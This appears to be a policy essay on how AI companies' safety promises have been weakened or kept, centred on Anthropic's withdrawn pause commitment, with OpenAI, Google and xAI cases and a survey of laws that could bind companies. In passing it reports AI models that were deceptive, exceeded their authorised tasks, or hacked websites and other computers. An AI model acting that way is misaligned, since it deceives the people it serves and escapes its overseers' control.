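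A footnote in the same version made a bigger change. In 2023, Anthropic had allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and had refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The main text still committed Anthropic to pausing training if security was not ready.

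The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records two more changes in spring 2025, as the company's models approached level 3. In March Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. On 14 May it decided that level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do this, and that criminals were more likely to misuse a model through a jailbreak, a trick that gets past its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard shortly before meeting it, since it switched on the level 3 safeguards that same month.

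Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version with this change, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew that commitment nine months later.

| Version | Promise about pausing | Main exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards lag behind capabilities | An extreme emergency |
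| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause training until the required security is in place | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | As before | As before |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Anthropic has a clear lead, or every close rival is demonstrably safe |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | As in 3.0, with a statement that Anthropic may also choose to pause in other cases | As in 3.0 |

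### Anthropic's reasons and what replaced the promise

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

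Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most dangerous models on its own. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

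Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as those of level 3. The old policy treated security against state hackers as a future requirement, while the new one recommends it to the industry. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review.

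Anthropic kept a smaller promise to pause in the July 2026 version. It says it will delay development if it has a "highly capable" model, no competitor is close to building one, and it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay would end once Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic would also delay if all its close competitors could make such an argument and it had fallen behind them on safety.

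Neither case covers a close race against a careless rival, when Anthropic would probably lose the most by pausing. In that situation, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic has also changed what triggers the promise, revising its definition of a highly capable model in April and again in July. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Under the July revision, a model would not meet the second test if AI was greatly speeding up research but other obstacles kept overall progress from accelerating. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but someone who had expected the promise to apply in that case would now be disappointed.

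### The dispute over the withdrawal

Holden Karnofsky led the revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he takes significant responsibility for the revision and writes that he had been pushing for it for about a year. He had helped METR develop the original idea for such policies in 2023, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and joined full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a financial interest in the company.

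Karnofsky argues that people misunderstood what these policies were for. He says he wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main aim. METR suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead when it first described the idea, and Karnofsky proposed one too in his 2024 primer.

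Karnofsky also argues that the old promise had begun to do harm. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have security against state hackers ready by then without pausing, or slowing down so much that it had the same effect. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He believes that Anthropic's actual judgements were reasonable. Still, this is a serious problem for any commitment that lets a company decide whether its own threshold has been crossed, because a heavier obligation gives the company a stronger reason to conclude that it hasn't.

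In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. His main source is Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state hackers. Habryka also points to an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, rebuked a critic for calling the conditions for a pause unclear. Hubinger quoted the promise and pointed out that it was in big bold type.

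Hubinger replied that he had only defended the clarity of the conditions and never claimed that they would stay the same. Habryka answered, in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The 2023 text gives each of them some support, since it contained both the promise, in bold type, and a procedure for amending it. But Anthropic had also told the British government that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the promise always depended on what other companies did.

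The critics accept that some circumstances could justify breaking the promise. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, though for other reasons he would like the company to stop building more powerful models. But he thinks a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, even when it has to break it. Mowshowitz agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to. He now treats all the company's remaining commitments as statements of intent.

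Around 2022, Anthropic employees told people that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later did, and its defenders pointed out that it had never formally promised not to. But people had decided whether to support the company partly based on what the employees had said.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, supports the new policy but concedes that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements about it, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. He accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment. He recalls that staff could read early discussions of something like the new approach in January 2025. Anthropic therefore published two further versions of the old policy, with the promise intact, while its staff were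 discussing a replacement.

Williams and Freund (2026), of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had three options: keep its promise to pause and actually do so, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the last because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much danger it was adding. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they came to value the risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

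They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are too high. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will get much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. They suggest that Anthropic could have offered some easy commitments in exchange, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it releases a very capable model.

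Williams and Freund were less alarmed than others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Karnofsky doubts that any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. If informed people had these doubts in 2023, the promise to pause was never very credible, whatever Anthropic intended.

### Why the promise failed

Turnover explains very little of this, because Anthropic's founders were still in charge. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that the change was not a U-turn and that it made no sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky was new to the company, but he had helped invent the kind of promise he was now withdrawing, so he was hardly a successor with different priorities.

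That leaves temptation and new facts, and comparing Anthropic's reasons with what it knew in 2023 can help distinguish them. The difficulty of the safeguards was not new, since Anthropic wrote then that meeting the higher levels might require research breakthroughs. It promised to pause if it could not meet them, so finding the safeguards out of reach does not excuse it from that promise.

Competition was not new either, and Anthropic had already considered it when writing the emergency exception. The government's inaction was more of a disappointment, because the original plan relied on regulation arriving in time. But Karnofsky writes that Anthropic had not discovered this recently and that it did not prompt the revision.

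The ambiguity of the tests is the best candidate for a new fact, but the 2024 policy already addressed it. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it, as it did for level 3. The same rule would have worked at the next level, though it would have been much more burdensome. The company did learn that a pause based on ambiguous evidence might not persuade anyone else to slow down, which makes the pause less valuable as well as burdensome.

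Temptation, in the economists' sense, therefore seems to be the main cause, with new facts contributing. People can be tempted in this sense without being greedy. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely believe that the world is safer if they stay at the frontier, and Kydland and Prescott's policymaker also means well when it builds the dams. Much of the promise's benefit came early, when it attracted staff and encouraged other companies to publish frameworks. The same people who made the promise withdrew it before it required its main sacrifice.

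It is less certain whether a party that favoured the promise and gains nothing from breaking it would also have dropped it. METR fits that description fairly closely. METR's Chris Painter liked the new emphasis on transparent reporting and took the change as evidence that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the technology. But he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

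### Promises at OpenAI, Google and xAI

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team had never received close to the promised 20 per cent.

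OpenAI seems to have been tempted to break its promise because computing power became more valuable once the company could use it to build and run popular products. Altman was chief executive both when OpenAI pledged the computing power and when it dissolved the team meant to receive it, although most of the board had changed after his brief dismissal. OpenAI had never disclosed how much of the 20 per cent the team should get each year, which made it hard for outsiders to prove a breach before the four years were over.

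In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause stricter than an unconditional right to follow rivals. But if several companies have such clauses, the least careful developer can give all the others grounds to weaken their safeguards.

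In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. This promise had no trigger and had applied for almost seven years when Google removed the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security. Sundar Pichai ran Google on both dates, and its founders kept most of the votes. The international situation had become more dangerous, but the market for military AI had also grown, and Google gains from selling to it.

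xAI set itself a limit that was easy to meet. Its August 2025 framework tied the release of a model to a test of whether it lies under pressure, and the model had to lie less than half the time. xAI's main model, Grok 4, had been on sale since July and scored 43 per cent. In November, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 49 per cent. Two results are too few to show that xAI was using up its margin, as European governments did with theirs. But a company that sets a limit just above the score of a product it already sells has promised very little.

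### Restraint that cost something

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, wrote after Anthropic's change that, with one exception, he could recall only cases in which the companies had gone back on a promise to do something safe and expensive later. His exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and chose Google and an ethics board. The level 3 safeguards are a good candidate for a second exception. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic had to run extra models that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons, keep updating them, make partners who sell its models use them too, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the safeguards blocked. He thinks Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very much like its old policy.

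Anthropic also accepted the burden of these safeguards without proof that they were necessary. Nine months after switching them on, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But its models stayed on sale throughout, and the company considered the burden reasonable. Karnofsky concludes that promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable. That is good advice for getting work done, but a promise to pause matters most when a company cannot put the safeguards in place in time.

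In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision delayed new sales in a very competitive market, but only by weeks. It also made commercial sense, because businesses do not want to buy an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

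### The cases side by side

| Promise | When it applied | Outcome | Had control changed? | Cause that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: level 3 safeguards | When a model might have reached level 3 | Switched on in May 2025, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard | No | Kept |
| Anthropic, 2023: define level 4 tests in advance | Before training a level 3 model | Dropped in March 2025 | No | Temptation or new facts |
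| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards lag | When capabilities outran safeguards | Exception widened in 2024, promise withdrawn in 2026 | No | Mainly temptation, some new facts |
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of computing power for one team | Over four years | Reportedly never delivered; team dissolved in 2024 | Same chief executive, mostly new board | Temptation |
| OpenAI, 2023: safeguards for high-risk models | When a model reached a threshold | Exception for rivals' conduct added in 2025 | Same chief executive | Temptation, anticipated in the text |
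| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | At once | Removed in 2025 | No | Temptation and new facts |
| xAI, 2025: a limit on lying | At each release | Grok 4.1 scored just under the limit | No | Met, but a weak limit |
| OpenAI, 2026: alignment standards | Before release | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | No | Kept |

In all of these cases, the company weakened its commitments under the same chief executive who led it when it made them. A mechanism that binds only successors would have prevented none of these changes. Turnover would add to this problem. The table cannot show that successors would behave better, because leading AI companies have so rarely replaced their chief executives.

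The cases are also well-known ones, and broken promises attract more attention than kept ones, so the table does not show how often companies keep their promises. It does suggest that they keep them when the sacrifice is moderate and has a foreseeable end, since both clear cases of restraint were of that kind.

### The price of a broken promise

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to be the first to build it, and the organisers cited the company's withdrawal of its promise to pause. Early signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

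The statement appeared on 18 November, one day before Anthropic's record share offering began trading. Investors had known about the withdrawn promise for nine months and bought the shares anyway. If breaking the promise harms Anthropic, it is more likely to do so by making recruitment harder or by reducing regulators' trust in the company's next promise. Neither effect would show up in the share price on the first day.

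Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the delay in training the next model, but the timing alone cannot show whether the criticism influenced him.

Companies that see such penalties could reasonably conclude that it is safer to promise less. A reader who commented under Mowshowitz's post had lost all faith in Anthropic's promises, but was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic more harshly for breaking them than they punished OpenAI, which in the reader's view had never taken safety seriously.

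## What the law can enforce, and what a new government can undo

Criticism is a weak penalty for a broken promise because a company can put up with it. Courts and regulators can impose stronger penalties. A legal duty also binds the company itself, so, like the company's debts and leases, it remains in force under a new chief executive.

A regulator's order can still constrain a company after its owner changes, as happened at Twitter. In May 2022, Twitter paid $150 million for misusing customers' phone numbers and email addresses, and accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to guard personal data more strictly. Elon Musk bought the company five months later. According to a 2024 letter from Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, Musk told staff to give outside writers full access to Twitter's systems, which would have broken the order. Long-serving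 security employees limited what the writers could see. The company also asked a federal court to lift the order, and lost.

### Suing over a safety promise

No American law makes companies keep public promises in general. Several older bodies of law cover part of the ground.

| Route | Who can sue | For what | After a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | Its own loss from the breach | The duty continues if the buyer takes over the whole company, but someone who buys only the model can usually leave it behind |
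| Consumer protection | The FTC, state attorneys general and sometimes customers | Misleading claims | The company stays liable, and FTC orders usually bind successors |
| Securities | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | False statements to investors | Old claims survive, but a buyer who takes the company private has far less to disclose |
| Negligence | People whom a careless company has harmed | The harm | The company stays liable |

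A published safety framework is probably not a contract, because the company makes its promise to the whole world and nobody gives anything specific in return. An employee who took a job because of the promise could ask a court to enforce it, arguing that they reasonably relied on it. Anthropic would have a good defense, because its 2023 policy included a procedure for amending the policy, which made it less reasonable to rely on the text staying the same.

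A company can put the same promise into a contract with a customer, an investor or a government. The other party can then sue if the company breaks the promise, but it can also waive its rights, and a court will normally award only compensation for that party's own losses. A business customer may lose very little even if the breach endangers thousands of strangers. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is stronger in this respect, because the attorney general has a duty to protect the charity.

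The FTC can act without a contract because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deception, which Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A broken promise to pause fits this test poorly. If the company meant the promise when it made it, it misled nobody at the time. A court could also find that the promise was not material, because a subscriber who wants help with a spreadsheet may not care about future training runs. The FTC would have a much easier case against a company that falsely claims to test every model before release.

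The agency is now looking into claims of this kind. Its inquiry began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives twelve days later.

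If the FTC finds deception, the most likely result is an order like Twitter's, which would typically last twenty years and bind the company under any owner. But the people who enforce the order can also change. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the FTC, so the president can now dismiss its commissioners at will. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the president's AI task force.

Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, people who bought in the offering can sue it over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Later buyers have to show that the company lied or was reckless about the truth.

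Companies protect themselves by warning investors about nearly everything. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One of them is that models may develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who received these warnings can hardly complain later that safety fell behind. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own, but thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason, since investors could sue over an ambitious promise in such a document.

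Securities law can even discourage a pause. Shareholders who lose money because a company stops selling may have a claim if it never told them it might stop. A broken safety promise costs them money only if the share price falls when the news comes out, and the success of Anthropic's offering suggests that it may not fall.

Negligence law also gives voluntary promises legal force, but more indirectly. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge whether a company was careless by looking at what similar companies do. So if most developers have adopted a safety practice, dropping it can count against a company in court. But victims can sue only after they have been harmed, and the standard will fall if all the developers drop the practice together.

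### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 turned the safety framework from a custom into a legal duty. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording. The EU's AI Act covers more models because it presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one accepted way to comply with the Act.

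| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| What the company must publish | Its framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | A summary if this is needed to manage the risks; the EU's AI Office gets the full framework |
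| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| How it may amend the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Send the AI Office the new text, with reasons, within five working days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
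| Who can enforce it | The attorney general | The attorney general | The European Commission |

For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compares California's $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Fining OpenAI that amount would be like fining someone with $100,000 in savings about 14 cents. A court might find several violations in one episode, but the total would matter only if it found a great many.

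Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Its law is the only one of the three that requires an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits do not begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

These duties survive a takeover because the company that trained the model is still the same company. It is less clear whether they survive a sale of the model alone. California and New York both define a developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a buyer who acquires a finished model and trains nothing may fall outside the definition. The New York State Senate's text does at least require a developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of the model changes. A privately held developer must list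 everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, but a publicly traded one need list only those who own at least half. The state will therefore learn less about a company's owners after it lists on a stock market.

### A duty to follow rules that the company can rewrite

In California and New York, a company must follow its framework but may change it at any time. Suppose the framework forbids releasing a model above a certain threshold until specific safeguards work, and the company has such a model but hasn't finished the safeguards. Releasing it would be a violation. But the board can delete the clause on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the new text with a justification up to 30 days after the change. Kydland and Prescott wanted a long delay before a rule change took effect, but under these laws the public can learn of a change after the company has already released a model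 under it.

Neither law sets a standard for the justification, beyond a general ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so "Our competitors have not paused" would presumably be sufficient.

Anthropic's conduct shows a second way around the duty. Gallagher, whose organisation tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy it. This document was much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and sorted risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the withdrawal. It would not have done so even if the voluntary policy had been the one written to satisfy the law, because Anthropic published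 the new version and its reasons straight away.

A company can also dispute what its own framework means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics argued that this rating obliged the company to add safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability. In August 2025, a week after publishing its limit on lying, xAI released a coding model that lied in 71.9 per cent of cases. It argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. California's law was not yet in force then, but now that it is, only the attorney general can take such a dispute to court.

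The state laws still create a public record of changes, which outsiders often lacked before. SB 53 also protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. And a company must describe how it updates its framework and then follow that description. A cautious company could therefore state in its framework that no weakening takes effect for twelve months. An earlier release under weaker rules would then break the law, though the fine would still be small.

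The EU's rules give companies less room to weaken their commitments. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks contain. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code also agree to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They choose the criteria themselves, so they can loosen them. But the Commission can reject their reasoning, demand further measures and, as a last resort, order a model off the European market. It is the only one of the three enforcers with a clear power to refuse a weakened commitment. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, and nobody yet knows whether it would order a leading American model off the market during a trade dispute.

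### What became of the federal commitments of 2023

The companies that made promises to the White House in July 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the text did not say how safety test results would affect decisions to release a model. They also doubted that the promises would have much force without legislation. Congress passed none, and when companies were later scored on the promises, their results varied widely.

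In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to legally require developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share their safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make this reporting routine, but had not finished it when Biden left office. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump ordered agencies to find and undo what they had done under Biden's order.

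The US AI Safety Institute lasted longer, though in altered form. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. No statute had created the institute, so the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could change it on his own authority. In June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, narrowed its mission to voluntary standards and national security risks, and told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation. The testing continued, and both companies were still working with the centre later that year, presumably because both sides found the work useful.

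The administration then began to oppose state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws and, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. The FTC (2026), which has five seats, then voted 2–0 to approve a draft policy on state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs.

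By October 2026 the same administration was moving the other way. According to Curi, unreleased models had hacked websites, and Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, announced that every company must report and fix such incidents immediately. The president was the same, so new facts probably explain this change better than turnover does. But the effect on a company planning years ahead is similar, because federal policy on AI safety has changed direction twice in less than two years.

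### How hard each instrument is to undo

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Usual time needed | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | A day | Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day |
| Agreement with an agency | Either side | Days or weeks | The testing agreements outlived the institute's old name and mission |
| Agency regulation | The agency, after public comment and with reasons that a court can review | A year or more | The Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule |
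| Treaty | In practice, often the president | Three months to a year of notice | The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice |
| Statute | The legislature and usually the executive, or a court | Months or years | Colorado replaced its AI law before the original ever applied |

Treaties rank low because leaving one can be much easier than making one. In the United States, the Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, but presidents have left several without asking Congress, and the courts have been reluctant to intervene. The Paris agreement was even easier to join and leave, because no president sent it to the Senate. The first international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, lets a country leave on about three months' notice. Other governments can punish a departure, which may be why new leaders of democracies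 seldom end alliances early. Congress can also make leaving harder, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or a new act of Congress.

A statute stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it, so a divided legislature protects it. Similar laws in several states add protection, because a developer that wanted to escape its duties would need California, New York and Illinois all to repeal their laws, or Congress to override them with a single act.

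Statutes seem most vulnerable between passing and taking effect. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, contains no such ban. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it a substantial overhaul.

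A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI law in April 2026, and the legislature replaced the law within weeks, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the AI Act, by twelve or sixteen months, depending on the kind of system. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates that amendment to 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules were due to begin.

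In each case, legislators faced the strongest pressure shortly before the duty became expensive, when no company had yet built its business around complying. A law requiring a pause at some future level of capability would remain vulnerable in this way for years.

A government can also weaken a statute without repealing it. An attorney general can decline to sue, and neither California nor New York lets private citizens sue instead. A court may find that a state has regulated too much business outside its borders. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's law is more likely to survive such a challenge, because it covers only models that companies develop or operate at least partly there. SB 53 also gives way to federal law, and to any contract between a federal body and a developer that strictly conflicts with it. A new administration might therefore exempt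 a company from part of California's law by signing a contract with it.

### The three federal proposals

Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much depends on the officials in charge.

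Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act leaves the most to officials, because it contains no binding safety standards. Under a president who dislikes regulation, the regulator could do almost nothing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a model would stay unreleased if officials did nothing. An administration hostile to regulation could still approve every model, but it would have to take responsibility for each approval.

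The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended harm that their models cause to third parties. Courts could apply that rule whoever was president. Other parts of the draft, such as limits on how quickly capabilities may grow, would apply only if officials chose to impose them. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in the summer of 2027, they would take effect around January 2029, when a new president takes office. Statutes have been easiest to loosen during this kind of wait between passage and taking effect.

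### Whether to make the promises law now

The usual argument against early legislation is that nobody knows enough to write it well. Wildeford cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a warning, because its reviews can delay clean energy projects for four or five years. He would prefer companies to try out practices voluntarily first, as airlines did before regulators adopted their standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

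SB 53 has already had this problem. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system hacked into other computers. Most of the law's definitions of a reportable incident require death, injury or enormous damage. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called the omission a mistake. But a broader law would have covered the incident, so the case is at least as much an argument against narrow rules as against early ones.

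Companies may also capture their regulator, meaning they end up steering it, because they know the most about the technology and employ many of the people who understand it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make their advice wrong, but they suggest that a new regulator could hire few experts without ties to the industry.

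The main reply is that waiting is also risky. Wildeford himself points out that dam safety laws followed a dam failure, and that the worst AI accidents might leave nobody to learn from them. AI developers may have a few years to turn good habits into law, whereas aviation had decades. Gallagher adds that companies which write their own rules will gradually adopt the weakest ones, so leaving the standards to them is also a kind of regulatory capture. She prefers the arrangement in financial accounting, where an independent body of experts writes the standards and a government agency oversees it.

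The objection about fast change applies mainly to laws that fix a technical threshold, such as a number of computing operations, and much less to laws about how companies may change their promises. A legislature can require a company to give six months' notice or get an outside body's consent before weakening its framework, without knowing what models will be like in 2030. Such a rule could still do harm if new facts made a promise dangerous to keep, so it would need some provision for emergencies. New York may not need another statute to move in this direction, because its new AI office can write rules to carry out the RAISE Act and may consider asking companies to publish more. The courts would have to decide whether that power extends to requiring advance notice of changes.

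## Proposed ways to bind a company's future leaders

A company can bind its future leaders without waiting for a legislature. To compare the ways of doing so, suppose that in 2027 a company promises not to deploy any model that can help design new biological weapons until an outside reviewer confirms that the model's safeguards prevent this. In 2031 it builds such a model. By then the company has a new chief executive and perhaps new owners. The reviewer has not finished, and the company loses sales every month it waits.

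### Slowing down changes to the promise

A notice period lets new leaders weaken a safety commitment, but the weaker version takes effect only after a delay, such as twelve months. A stricter rule requires two votes. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by approving the change both before and after a general election. A company's charter could similarly require the board to approve a weaker commitment both before and after shareholders next elect directors.

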